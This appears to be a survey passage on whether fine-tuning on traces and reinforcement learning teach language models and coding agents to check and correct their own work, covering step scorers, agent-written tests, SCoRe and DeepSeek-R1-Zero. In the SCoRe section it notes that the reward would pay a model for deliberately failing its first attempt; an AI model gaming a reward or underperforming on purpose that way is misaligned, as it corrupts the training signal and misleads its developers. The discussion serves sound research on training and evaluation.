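A reader can judge the lines of a proof. An agent's steps are harder to judge because they are actions, such as opening a file or running a search, and a sensible search may find nothing. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* notes that whether a single action was correct is often unclear, so scorers have to estimate it from the outcome of the task. These estimates have the same problem as Math-Shepherd's labels, because a careless action can still end in success.

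Some tasks provide more information for judging steps. For a model that answers questions from retrieved documents, *PRO-Step* scores whether each step is logical and whether the retrieved passages support it. This covers the use of outside sources, a part of checking that mathematical scorers mostly leave out. *BioPRM* (2026) works with biological laboratory protocols, which already come divided into steps. It judges each step, identifies the type of error and gives a separate verdict on the whole protocol.

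Scoring a long task also creates a statistical problem. Suppose software stops an agent whenever a step's score looks bad, and each step of a successful run has a 5% chance of triggering a false alarm. If the alarms are independent, a successful run of 20 steps has a 64% chance of being stopped. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, deal with this by looking at the whole sequence of scores up to step *t*:

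$$M_t = \frac{p(S_1,\dots,S_t \mid \text{failure})}{p(S_1,\dots,S_t \mid \text{success})}$$

If $M_t$ is 20, that sequence of scores is 20 times as likely in a run that will fail as in one that will succeed. With exact probabilities, stopping the agent when $M_t$ reaches 20 would stop at most 5% of successful runs, however long they last. In practice, the researchers estimate the ratio from earlier runs and use some of those runs to set the threshold. To be 95% sure that the threshold stops at most 5% of successful runs, they need to set it using at least 59 successful runs.

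On one dataset, stopping bad runs early kept up to 90% of an agent's accuracy while using 80% of the tokens. The method works with any scorer. It doesn't change the agent, so the agent is just as likely to make the same mistake on its next task.

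## Do records of tool use teach a model to check?

Stopping a bad run saves computing power, but the agent learns nothing from it. Developers can also train a model on records of an agent's runs. These tool-use traces contain information from outside the model, which it can't get by rereading its work. The model that checked a remainder by repeating its calculation got 13 both times because it had no new evidence. A calculator would have returned the right number whatever the model expected.

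Suppose a Python function that averages a list of numbers crashes when the list is empty, and its owner wants it to return 0 instead. An agent might fix it like this:

| The model writes | The tool returns | The repository keeps |
|---|---|---|
| An edit: `if numbers is None: return 0` | File saved | – |
| A test on an empty list | Error: division by zero | – |
| A second edit: `if not numbers: return 0` | File saved | `if not numbers: return 0` |
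| The same test | Passed | – |

The first edit handles a missing list (`None`) but not an empty one, as the error message shows. The repository, where a project stores its code, keeps only the line in the third row. A careful programmer would save the test too, but normally not the failure or the abandoned edit. A model trained on the repository therefore gets the correct line without any sign that someone doubted it.

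In *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested whether the lost material is useful by having an AI reviewer look for problems in code that agents had written, with and without the agents' traces. The reviewer found 23.0% of the known problems from the final code alone and 25.9% with the full trace. When the researchers organized the trace into a map linked to the evidence, the reviewer found 30.4%. Traces therefore contain information that the final code lacks, though much of it is hard to find in pages of command output.

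### Which parts of a trace the model learns to write

Training usually treats the first two columns of the table differently. Developers commonly mask the user's request and the tool outputs, as Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *TrajLong*, but the agent's reasoning, tool calls and replies still count towards the loss. Ye and colleagues masked planted errors in retry data in much the same way. In the example, training makes the model more likely to run the test and, after reading the error, to write the second edit. The model reads "division by zero" but doesn't learn to produce it. However, the mistaken first edit also counts towards the loss, so the model learns to write that too.

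One reason to leave tool outputs out of the loss is that they contain a lot of noise, but the model still uses computing power to process the masked tokens. Some developers include tool outputs in the loss, since predicting what a test will print may teach a model what its edits do. Peng and colleagues instead turned traces into questions, such as what a file contained after a series of edits. With the same number of training tokens, this worked better than raw traces, masked or unmasked. Keeping track of edits is useful to an agent, but it doesn't amount to checking them.

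### Tools for the next sentence, tools for the last one

Early work on tools had two separate aims, one of which was to supply facts or sums that a model lacked. In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a model to decide when to call a calculator, a search engine or other tools, starting from a handful of examples of each, and to use the results to predict the text that came next. This kind of call happens before the model writes the fact or sum, so there is nothing yet to check.

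In *CRITIC* (2023), a model drafted an answer, criticized it with the help of a tool and revised it, repeating this until the model judged the answer correct. This is checking in the full sense, but the procedure came from a prompt with examples, and the model doesn't follow it without that prompt. Training on traces is an attempt to make the model check without being prompted to.

### Rebuilding the work behind a code change

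GitHub, the largest public host of code, preserves more of a programmer's working process than a textbook preserves of its author's. A pull request, which proposes a change to a project, may include the bug report, several commits (saved steps) and reviewers' comments. Two teams, both starting from the pretrained model Qwen2.5-72B, used millions of pull requests for mid-training.

In *Kimi-Dev*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on about 150 billion tokens. Roughly 50 billion came from final code changes and 20 billion from sequences of commits. The rest was 20 billion tokens of synthetic text, used four times. Half of the synthetic text showed an agent opening and searching files with simulated tools that couldn't run code, so it included no failing tests.

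The researchers also invented moments in which the agent changes course. They had the agent open a file that the real programmer hadn't changed, and inserted a line such as "I realize that I do not need to modify this file". They followed this with the programmer's actual commits, presenting each commit message as the agent's reasoning. This closely resembles the retry data that Ye and colleagues made for arithmetic, and it has a similar weakness. The researchers knew that the file was irrelevant because they had seen the finished change, whereas an agent has to work that out from the file.

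*daVinci-Dev* (2026) starts from something very close to the omission hypothesis. It argues that training data usually shows successful final states and leaves out the failed checks, error messages and revisions that led to them. Its remedy has two parts:

1. Reconstructed records (68.6 billion tokens). Each contains the bug report if there was one, the files the programmer needed, a model-written summary and the edits in order. Some also include reviewers' comments. The researchers found the relevant files by looking at which ones the programmer had changed, so the records contain no fruitless searching, and they contain no test results either.
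2. Real runs (3.1 billion tokens). The model GLM-4.6 tried to fix bugs in working copies of real projects, where it could run tests and read the errors. About 18,500 runs ended with all tests passing and 55,500 did not. The researchers kept both kinds and repeated the successful ones three times.

They tested the results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports with hidden tests for checking whether a fix works. The table includes a smaller model with 32 billion parameters. "SWE-smith runs" are an older public set of traces, mostly from Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

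| Mid-training | Fine-tuning | 32B model | 72B model |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| None | SWE-smith runs | 34.8% | 38.0% |
| Reconstructed records | SWE-smith runs | 39.5% | 46.4% |
| None | Successful real runs | 53.0% | 56.6% |
| Reconstructed records | Successful real runs | 54.1% | 58.2% |
| Reconstructed records and real runs | Successful real runs | 56.1% | 58.5% |
| Real runs only | None | 43.7% | 47.1% |

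The reconstructed records helped a lot when the fine-tuning data was weak, adding 8.4 percentage points for the larger model. With better fine-tuning data they added only 1.6, and putting real runs into mid-training added another 0.3. By far the largest difference came from the choice of traces for fine-tuning. Changing from the SWE-smith runs to the successful real runs raised the larger model from 38.0% to 56.6% with no mid-training at all. (The second set was also about six times as large, so its quality can't take all the credit.)

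The results for Kimi-Dev are similar. After fine-tuning on the SWE-smith runs, it scored about 46% before reinforcement learning and 48.6% after it, compared with 46.4% for the model that had mid-trained on less than half as many tokens. When the daVinci-Dev researchers fine-tuned the finished Kimi-Dev on their successful real runs, it scored 56.2%, slightly less than the 56.6% for a model with no mid-training. Mid-training on 150 billion tokens, including invented changes of mind, gave Kimi-Dev no visible advantage once it had good traces to imitate.

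Small differences in these scores mean little. OpenAI judged SWE-bench Verified unreliable in February 2026, according to *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

The scores also don't show whether the models checked anything. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) explains that the benchmark runs its hidden tests only after the agent has stopped. An agent that submits a correct fix without testing it scores the same as one that tests its fix and repairs two mistakes before submitting.

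Yang and colleagues tried to separate these cases. They took four versions of their model, from the pretrained one to the finished one, and fine-tuned each on the same traces. Then they counted the correct fixes after the agent's first repair, before it reran the tests, and again at the end. Over three attempts at each of the 500 problems, the pretrained version had 484 correct fixes after the first repair and gained 94 by the end. The finished version had 605 and gained 113. So of the finished version's 140 additional correct fixes, 121 came from better first repairs and 19 from what happened afterwards. Yang and colleagues call the measure coarse, since the later gain also reflects how well the agent writes tests. Still, the pattern matches the experiments with planted errors, where most of the benefit seemed to come from avoiding mistakes.

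### Computing or checking?

A model can run code to find an answer or to test one, and training that rewards right answers doesn't distinguish between the two. In *ReTool*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025) took written solutions to mathematics problems and replaced the hand calculations with code and its output. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on these solutions, then used reinforcement learning in which a right final answer scored 1 and a wrong one −1. On the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, the model scored 26.7% before training, 40.9% after fine-tuning and 67.0% after reinforcement learning. A model trained the same way with text alone reached 40.0%.

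Most of the evidence suggests that ReTool learned to compute. Its starting examples used code in place of arithmetic. During reinforcement learning, its answers became 40% shorter, which Feng and colleagues attribute mainly to code replacing long calculations, and it began to call the code earlier in its reasoning. By the end, nearly 98% of its answers contained code. It did learn one kind of checking by itself when it began to rewrite code after an error message, but this doesn't catch a program that solves the wrong equation and runs without errors.

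*START*, by Li, Xue and colleagues (2025), taught checking more directly, without reinforcement learning. The researchers first asked two reasoning models, QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1, to use Python, but this failed. They then inserted hints into QwQ's reasoning, often just after "Wait" or "Alternatively". The hints suggested doing a complex calculation or using Python to check whether the approach was correct. For programming problems, the hint was to run the code on the sample cases before answering. QwQ followed the hints, so it could already do these things, like the models in Tsui's tests that corrected themselves after "Wait".

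Li and colleagues collected about 12,000 problems that QwQ had failed without tools and solved with hints, and fine-tuned it on those solutions. They then used the resulting model to generate more solutions and fine-tuned QwQ again on those. The final model, START, used Python without hints and scored 66.7% on the 2024 AIME, compared with the 50.0% that Feng and colleagues list for QwQ. On one hard programming problem, QwQ had worked through a test case without running the code and got it wrong. START checked its work by running the code, found that the output didn't match the expected result, and fixed the code. But the mathematics hints mixed checking with calculation, and the scores don't show how much each contributed.

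The distinction is also unclear when agents write tests. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examined the test files that five models wrote on SWE-bench Verified. The files contained far more statements that print a value for the model to look at than assertions, which make the program fail if a stated condition is false. On the problems it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 20 such prints and 5 assertions. A printed value can expose a mistake only if the model notices that the value is wrong.

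### Counting the tests

Few studies directly measure checking before and after training. The clearest measurements are in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, for which Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-Coder, a 30-billion-parameter coding model, on 5,061 examples from agents' runs. They gave extra weight to runs in which the agent had corrected itself. The table shows how often the agent ran a test after a fix and how many problems it solved at the first attempt.

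| Benchmark | Tested after a fix, before training | After | Solved, before training | After |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SWE-bench Verified | 91.9% | 93.1% | 31.9% | 35.2% |
| SWE-bench Lite | 91.3% | 93.3% | 28.3% | 36.7% |
| SWE-PolyBench | 84.5% | 87.6% | 20.4% | 24.2% |
| DeepSWE | 23.5% | 25.1% | 0% | 0% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 11.1% | 18.5% | 2.3% | 15.7% |

Testing became more common on all five benchmarks, though usually by only one to three percentage points. On three of them, the model already tested its fixes at least 84% of the time, which left little room for an increase. The model had also had a lot of training as a coding agent, so these figures don't show what traces would do for a model that had never used a tool.

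The larger rise on SWE-bench Pro may have come from more runs lasting long enough to reach a test, rather than from a new habit. Before training, 39.4% of the runs there had a formatting error or ran out of room for text, and afterwards 25.7% did.

More testing doesn't reliably mean more solved problems, either. Chen, Peng and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 wrote new test files for 2.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them for 97.6% and solved 63.4%. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 to write tests, it did so on nearly every problem and solved 359, exactly as many as before. It gained 27 problems and lost 27 others. Telling Kimi K2 Thinking not to write tests halved the text it had to read and cost it 13 problems, a difference that could be chance. (Agents could still run a project's existing tests or try a line of code without saving a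 file, so a missing test file doesn't prove that an agent skipped checking.)

Some agents now check more than they need to. *Termination Lag* (2026) looked at what coding agents did after they first produced a correct fix. Running tests, writing checks and building the program took up 48% to 63% of the remaining steps. Of the runs that reached a correct fix, 1% to 8% later broke it and ended with a wrong one. For agents like these, the problem described by the omission hypothesis has largely gone away, at least when it comes to starting a check.

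Agents seem to have more room to improve at checking visual software. *CUA-SWE* (2026) reviewed 116 attempts in which agents edited a program and could also operate its windows and buttons. In 32 of them, the agent made its first edit without having observed the behavior it was supposed to change.

### Tests that can fail

A test provides evidence only if a wrong answer would fail it. In the averaging example, an agent could test its first edit on 2 and 4, get 3, and submit, even though the original broken function also returns 3 for those numbers.

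Mohsin and colleagues found that this sort of empty checking was common. They asked an agent to audit its fix up to three times, and it left the code unchanged in 78% to 85% of the audits. This procedure solved 36.8% of the problems, while a single attempt solved 37.8% in less than a quarter as many steps. They also tried a search that ran each test twice, once with the fix and once without it, and gave no credit for a test that passed both times. This search solved 52.8%, while picking from eight ordinary attempts solved 46.8% and took twice as many steps.

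They then put the same idea into reinforcement learning. The model wrote a fix and a test for it, and software produced deliberately broken versions of the fix. Hidden tests confirmed which versions were wrong. The part of the reward for checking was

$$V = \frac{k}{n} + 0.5\,[k=n] + h$$

where *n* is the number of wrong versions, *k* is the number that the model's test rejected, and the bracket is 1 if the test rejected all of them and 0 otherwise. The last term, *h*, is −0.5 if the test accepted the model's own fix when it was wrong, −0.25 if it rejected a right one, and 0 if its verdict was correct. A test that rejects three of four wrong versions and judges the fix correctly earns 0.75. Rejecting the fourth doubles that to 1.5. The total reward gave more weight to a correct fix than to everything else combined, so the model couldn't profit from writing good tests for bad code.

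After fine-tuning on traces, only 26.8% of the fixes that passed the model's tests were right. Reinforcement learning with a reward only for correct fixes raised this to 28.5%, and the full reward raised it to 41.7%. Before any training, the typical test contained no assertions, so almost any fix could pass it. Afterwards, it contained 11. The share of problems solved also rose, from 35.2% to 39.6% with the simpler reward and 43.0% with the full one.

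These results suggest that imitating traces or rewarding success does little to improve the quality of checks. The model improved when training scored the checks themselves, as DeepSeek did with proofs. But the tests still rejected just 74.0% of other models' natural mistakes, compared with 91.0% of wrong versions made by the methods used in training. Planted errors were also easier to catch than real ones in the multiplication and Sudoku experiments.

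Another problem is that the same model writes both the fix and the test. If it misreads the bug report, it can build the mistake into both. *ExecCritic* (2026) has a separate agent write the test without seeing the attempted fix, and the repairing agent can't change the test. With both agents trained for their jobs, the system solved 72.6% of SWE-bench Verified, 11.4 percentage points more than the original system without tests. Two agents can still misread the report in the same way, and the study found that poor tests could make repairs worse.

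### Where no tool can settle the matter

Even in programming, a tool checks only what the agent uses it to check. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, studied edits that name line numbers, such as "replace lines 40 to 52". If someone had added a single line higher up in the file, such edits overwrote the wrong text 99.1% of the time and raised no error. A later test would pass unless it covered the damaged part. A test also could not establish that the average of an empty list should be 0, because the owner of the code decided that, and another owner might prefer an error.

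Outside programming and mathematics, a model often has no test it can run to check its answer. It can search for a birthday, but the text it finds may be wrong or about another person with the same name. For a legal argument, a diagnosis from incomplete records or a forecast, the decisive evidence may not exist yet. Developers then have to rely on judgement, usually another model's. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) notes that methods that assess code without running it are easier to use but can be less reliable, and sometimes respond to style instead of whether the code works. Essays and legal advice vary in style even more than code does, which gives a judging model more chances to make this mistake.

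A habit learned with tools might still carry over to such subjects. The daVinci-Dev researchers tested their larger model on GPQA's science questions after mid-training on Python records and real runs. Its score rose from 43.3% to 44.9%, while its score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, rose from 64.3% to 76.7%. The small gain in science could have come from better checking, better reasoning or just more training, and the study didn't measure which.

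## Do written examples of self-correction teach the habit, or does reinforcement learning?

When no tool can settle a question, a model can still reread its answer and try again. People publish few examples of this, so developers have models write them. Suppose a jacket costs £80 after a 20% discount, and the question is what it cost before. A model adds 20% to £80 and answers £96, but the right answer is £100. Developers can turn this mistake into a fine-tuning example in several ways:

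1. Pair two attempts. They sample many answers, pick a wrong one and a right one, and join them, so that the text says £96 and then £100. This is cheap, but nothing in the text explains what was wrong with £96.
2. Ask for a critique. Another model, usually a stronger one, points out that the 20% applies to the original price. The first model then rewrites its solution, and the developers keep the new version if it is right.
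3. Copy a reasoning model. Its trace might say "That gives 96. Wait, 20% off 96 is 76.80" and then go on to the right answer. This version also shows how the model found the mistake.

These methods usually need problems with known answers, so that developers can discard wrong solutions. In *Reasoning Curriculum*, Pang, Kong and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek-R1 generate solutions to 20,000 mathematics problems and kept 10,000 solutions with correct answers. Critiques are harder to filter. When Zhang, Zhang and colleagues had a model criticize failed solutions step by step, only about 60% of the critiques were valid.

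### Why copying corrections can fail

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can learn self-correction by imitating it. They had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash solve 500 MATH problems, then told it that there might be an error in its solution and asked for a second attempt, without telling it whether its first answer was right.

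They then fine-tuned the model on two kinds of examples made from its own answers. One was its successful revisions, and the other was wrong and right attempts joined together. They also tried adding examples in which both attempts were right, to teach the model when to leave an answer alone. The last row of the table shows their own method, SCoRe, which uses reinforcement learning.

| Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
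|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Successful revisions | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Successful revisions and unchanged right answers | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Joined attempts | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Joined attempts and unchanged right answers | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

After training on successful revisions alone, the model changed even more right answers to wrong ones than before, as might be expected when the first attempt in every example was wrong. Adding examples of right answers left unchanged fixed this but made the model too reluctant to revise. In the fifth row, the second attempt never turned a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse. Kumar and colleagues use the term "behaviour collapse" for this pattern, in which the model learns to give its best answer first and then barely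 edit it.

They also found that as fine-tuning on joined attempts continued, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of old attempts, even on new problems, and worse at correcting its current ones. The examples contain mistakes the model made before training, but training changes which mistakes it makes.

The same thing happened in programming. After training on joined attempts, Gemini 1.0 Pro could repair 59.8% of another model's faulty programs, up from 47.3%. But when it revised its own programs on HumanEval, its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%. Wu and colleagues found a similar gap between planted and natural errors in multiplication and Sudoku.

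### Paying for improvement

In reinforcement learning, the model writes both attempts during training, so it practises on the mistakes it currently makes. This deals with the mismatch between old and new errors but doesn't prevent collapse, because a model can earn full reward on the training problems either by improving its answer between attempts or by getting it right the first time and repeating it. When Kumar and colleagues tried ordinary reinforcement learning, both attempts got better but the gap between them didn't grow.

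SCoRe tries to make repetition less attractive, and it does this in two stages. The first stage rewards only the second attempt and penalizes any change in the first:

$$R_1 = r_2 - \beta D$$

Here $r_2$ is 1 if the second attempt is right and 0 otherwise, *D* measures how far the model's first attempts have moved from the original model's, and β sets the size of the penalty. Since the model can't gain much from a better first attempt, it has to learn to improve on a bad one.

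The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for improvement:

$$R_2 = r_1 + r_2 + \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1)$$

(A weaker penalty for moving away from the original model applies as well.) The table shows what this pays if α is 2.

| First attempt | Second attempt | Reward without bonus | Reward with bonus |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Wrong | Right | 1 | 3 |
| Right | Right | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |
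| Right | Wrong | 1 | −1 |

As written, this formula gives a higher reward for failing and then succeeding than for being right twice, so a model could increase its reward by getting the first attempt wrong on purpose. There is little sign that this happened. First-attempt accuracy rose from 52.6% to 60.0% on MATH, though it fell from 53.7% to 52.4% on HumanEval.

Before SCoRe training, the second attempt lowered accuracy on MATH by 11.2 percentage points. After training, it raised accuracy by 4.4. Most of that change came from spoiling fewer right answers. Out of 500 problems, the number of right answers the model spoiled fell from 79 to 7, while the number of wrong answers it corrected rose only from 23 to 29. The evidence of correction is better on HumanEval, where the trained model's second attempt raised accuracy from 52.4% to 64.6%, and training nearly doubled the share of problems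 that went from wrong to right, from 7.9% to 15.2%.

Removing either part of the method reduced the gain between attempts on MATH, from 4.4 points to 2.2 without the first stage and to 2.6 without the bonus. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded just one attempt, the model gave its best first answers (61.8% correct), but accuracy fell to 59.4% on the second attempt, so training can improve a model's answers without improving its ability to reconsider them.

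SCoRe also uses software that always asks for a second attempt, so the model doesn't have to decide whether to look again. It learns how to respond to that request, and SCoRe trains it for only one such round.

### Did DeepSeek-R1-Zero learn to check by itself?

Reasoning models reconsider mid-answer without being told to. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, that seemed to pick up this habit from reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek started from a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and skipped fine-tuning because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model would try.

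For each question, R1-Zero wrote 16 answers. An answer earned a reward for being right and another for keeping its reasoning in the required format. The training then compared each answer's reward $r_i$ with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If 4 of the 16 answers are right and all 16 have the right format, each right answer scores about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The formula for these scores has no term for checking. Training reinforces the answers with positive scores and discourages the rest.

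During reinforcement learning, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its use of ten reflective words, including "wait", "mistake" and "check", rose five- to sevenfold. Halfway through one algebra problem, an intermediate version wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and began re-examining its steps. DeepSeek took this as a sign that a model with the right incentives develops such strategies by itself.

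The word counts are weaker evidence than they look because answers grew much longer during training, giving every word more chances to appear. "Wait" was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length, and accuracy and length both jumped, so some of the spike may come from the higher limit.

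A more basic objection is that the model could already reflect on its answers before reinforcement learning. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model for R1-Zero, on 500 MATH questions and found "Aha", "wait" and a fair amount of self-reflection in its answers. R1-Zero reflected more often, but its reflections didn't necessarily come with higher accuracy. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) reports that in an attempt to reproduce R1-Zero, self-reflection also appeared at epoch 0, before reinforcement learning could have taught it.

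*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) traced the word "wait" through the training of many open models. In 18 reinforcement learning runs that started from pretrained models that almost never wrote the word, accuracy on MATH500 rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, yet "wait" stayed below 0.05 per 1,000 tokens in 17 of the runs. None of the other reflective openings that the paper counted, such as "hmm" and "hold on", took its place. By contrast, 13 of 14 models began to write "wait" regularly after fine-tuning on reasoning traces. The table gives some examples.

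| Model and training | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens before | After |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-32B, reinforcement learning (Open-Reasoner-Zero) | 10.8% | 91.4% | 0 | under 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, imitation of DeepSeek-R1's traces | 35.8% | 89.5% | under 0.01 | 3.25 |
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning (General-Reasoner) | 71.2% | 79.0% | under 0.01 | 0.29 |
| Olmo 3 7B, mid-training | 0.1% | 35.7% | 0.04 | 4.03 |
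| Olmo 3 7B, reinforcement learning | 52.3% | 84.9% | 5.07 | 12.68 |

The models in the first two rows started from the same pretrained model. Their starting scores differ at least partly because their prompts differ. One was trained with rewards and the other on written traces, and they ended up about equally accurate, although only the second writes "wait". MATH500 is fairly easy for models this good, so a harder test might show a difference between them.

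General-Reasoner is the one exception among the 18 runs. It began to write phrases such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here", although the pretrained model had used "wait" once in 434,190 tokens. Kou and colleagues suspect that the model learned the pattern from reasoning text in its pretraining data. Olmo 3 started using the word during mid-training, which included thinking traces, and reinforcement learning then multiplied its use.

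Reinforcement learning also made the word "wait" a better sign that Olmo 3 had been given a faulty solution. The researchers gave the model partial solutions, with and without a planted arithmetic error, and checked whether its next two sentences contained "wait". Before reinforcement learning, the word appeared after 47.1% of the solutions with an error and 19.9% of those without. Afterwards, it appeared after 73.7% and 25.4%. So even if the model got the word from its training text, rewards for right answers improved how the model used it.

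The evidence so far concerns the word "wait", but a model can check its work without writing it. Reinforcement learning can even remove the word. Kou and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 512 traces whose sentences began with "Wait", after which it wrote the word about 7.5 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, the word did not appear in 3 million tokens, and accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%. Presumably, starting sentence after sentence with "Wait" does little to improve the answer, so training did not preserve it.

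### What a model needs before the rewards start

Gandhi and colleagues, who had counted instances of checking in mathematical web pages, tested the behaviour itself with Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, given 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

Two models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, went through the same reinforcement learning on a puzzle game, with 250 steps and four attempts per puzzle. Both started out poor at the game. Around step 30, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate, and it finished at about 60% accuracy, compared with about 30% for Llama.

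Before this training, Qwen verified results and backtracked more often than Llama. To test whether this caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama before reinforcement learning, a step they call priming. They used Countdown solutions written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, some with only backtracking and others that also included behaviours such as verification or setting subgoals.

| Llama's preparation | Result after reinforcement learning |
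|---|---|
| None | About 30% |
| Solutions that include backtracking | Large gains, up to Qwen's level or above |
| Solutions with all four behaviours but wrong answers | Same as with right answers |
| Empty reasoning, or filler as long as the real solutions | About 30% to 35% |
| Mathematical web text rich in the four behaviours | Similar to Qwen |
| Mathematical web text with few of them | Limited improvement |

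The filler result rules out the explanation that Llama only needed to get used to writing longer answers. Training on this empty reasoning even harmed Qwen, which stopped trying out the behaviours. More surprisingly, solutions that backtrack and verify but end in a wrong answer were as useful as correct ones, so Llama must have learned the behaviours from them, and the rewards could then teach it to reach the right answer.

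When the examples contained all four behaviours, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification and weakened the two kinds of planning. Gandhi and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning can only amplify behaviours that appear in successful attempts. If Llama never backtracks, reinforcement learning cannot reward it for backtracking.

How rare a habit can be before reinforcement learning misses it depends on the number of attempts. R1-Zero made 512 attempts per step, or about 5.3 million in total. At the 0.6% rate that Zhu and colleagues measured in a small pretrained Qwen model, it would have reconsidered in about three attempts per step. At a rate of one in a million, it would have reconsidered about five times in the whole run, and some of those attempts would have ended in wrong answers. A small run on a model like Llama may therefore miss a habit that a much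 larger run would find and strengthen.

The last two rows of the table matter most for the omission hypothesis. Both sets of web text had 8.3 million tokens in the same question-thought-answer format, but one showed more of the four behaviours. Llama caught up with Qwen only after training on that set. This supports the idea that a model's training text limits what it later learns to do.

But the support is only partial. The richer text contained planning as well as checking, though the examples with backtracking alone suggest that planning wasn't essential. Qwen also had the behaviours without added training, and because its original training text isn't public, we can't tell whether ordinary text supplied them or its developers had included something better. Also, 8.3 million tokens is tiny by pretraining standards, so a small addition had a large effect, as in Tsui's fine-tuning experiment.

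Countdown also favours trial and error more than most tasks do, as Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge. In mathematics, the runs that Kou and colleagues examined made large gains while rarely using the word "wait". The two results may conflict less than they seem to. Early in its training, Qwen wrote checks without the word "wait", such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it tried one combination after another without comment.

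Measuring the behaviour instead of the word can also be unreliable, because the models used to label it can disagree. Gandhi and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini label the behaviours. Kou and colleagues tried two model judges on 60 sentences from Olmo 3 and compared them with a panel of people. According to the panel, revisions rose from 1.3% to 15.9% during reinforcement learning. One judge's labels also showed a rise, but the other's showed a fall from 26.0% to 12.9%. The experiments with filler and wrong answers don't have this weakness, because their results are scores in a game.

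### Examples first, then rewards

Many developers now use both methods. Pang and colleagues fine-tuned models on their 10,000 traces, then trained them with reinforcement learning, first on mathematics and then on a mixture of subjects. They also tried leaving out the earlier stages. The table gives average scores on tests in six subjects.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Traces, mathematics rewards, mixed rewards | 61.3 | 51.5 |
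| Traces, mixed rewards | 57.7 | 47.0 |
| Mixed rewards only | 55.1 | 41.9 |

Traces helped both models, Llama more. In some subjects, though, the version without the mathematics stage backtracked about as often as the full version but scored lower. Pang and colleagues infer that a model quickly picks up the surface features of good reasoning through imitation, and that reinforcement learning turns them into better answers. The full version also had an extra stage of training, which may explain part of its lead.

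Zhang, Zhang and colleagues added written corrections to reinforcement learning. The training formula compares the rewards for a group of attempts at the same question, so if every attempt is wrong, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from them. In that case, their method has the model revise its attempts using critiques and adds some of the revisions to the group. This raised Qwen3-8B's average on eight tests by about 4.5 points over the same kind of reinforcement learning without critiques. In another experiment, the model wrote its own critiques and scored 66.7% on the 2024 AIME, a gain of 16.7 points, or about five of the 30 problems.

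However, the training treats each revision as a direct answer to the original question, without the failed attempt or the critique, so the model learns the repaired solution but the training text again leaves out the correction.

### When the examples hold a model back

Written examples of backtracking also show a particular way of searching, which may be a poor one. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* compared two ways of training small models from scratch on Countdown. One model learned from full records of a search program that explored one branch at a time and went back at each dead end, and the other from correct solutions only. At test time, with the same amount of computing power, the first model searched within one long answer, while the second made many short attempts and counted as successful if any was right.

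The model trained without examples of backtracking did better. It usually needed fewer than ten attempts, far fewer than the number of dead ends the search program hit, so it had learned a more efficient way to search. The other model copied the program's inefficient search. Increasing its size from 3 million to 144 million parameters didn't help, because the program had solved only 57% of the training puzzles.

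Spelling out every step also hurt performance. When the researchers removed one step from the end of each search, so that the model had to work it out without writing it down, it did about as well as the model trained on solutions alone.

Backtracking did better than many short attempts on hard Sudoku puzzles. These puzzles need a much deeper search, and the program that wrote the examples had solved 98% of them. The comparison also favors short attempts because anyone can check a Countdown or Sudoku answer. A right answer among 64 attempts is much less useful if nobody can tell which one it is.

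After reinforcement learning, the backtracking model solved nearly 70% of the Countdown test puzzles, well above the 57% solved by the program it had copied, and its searches no longer resembled the program's. The reinforcement learning used puzzles the model had already seen. The model trained on solutions got better at its first attempt, but its attempts became less varied, so further ones added little. Imitating examples of backtracking can therefore work poorly on its own and still give reinforcement learning something useful to improve.

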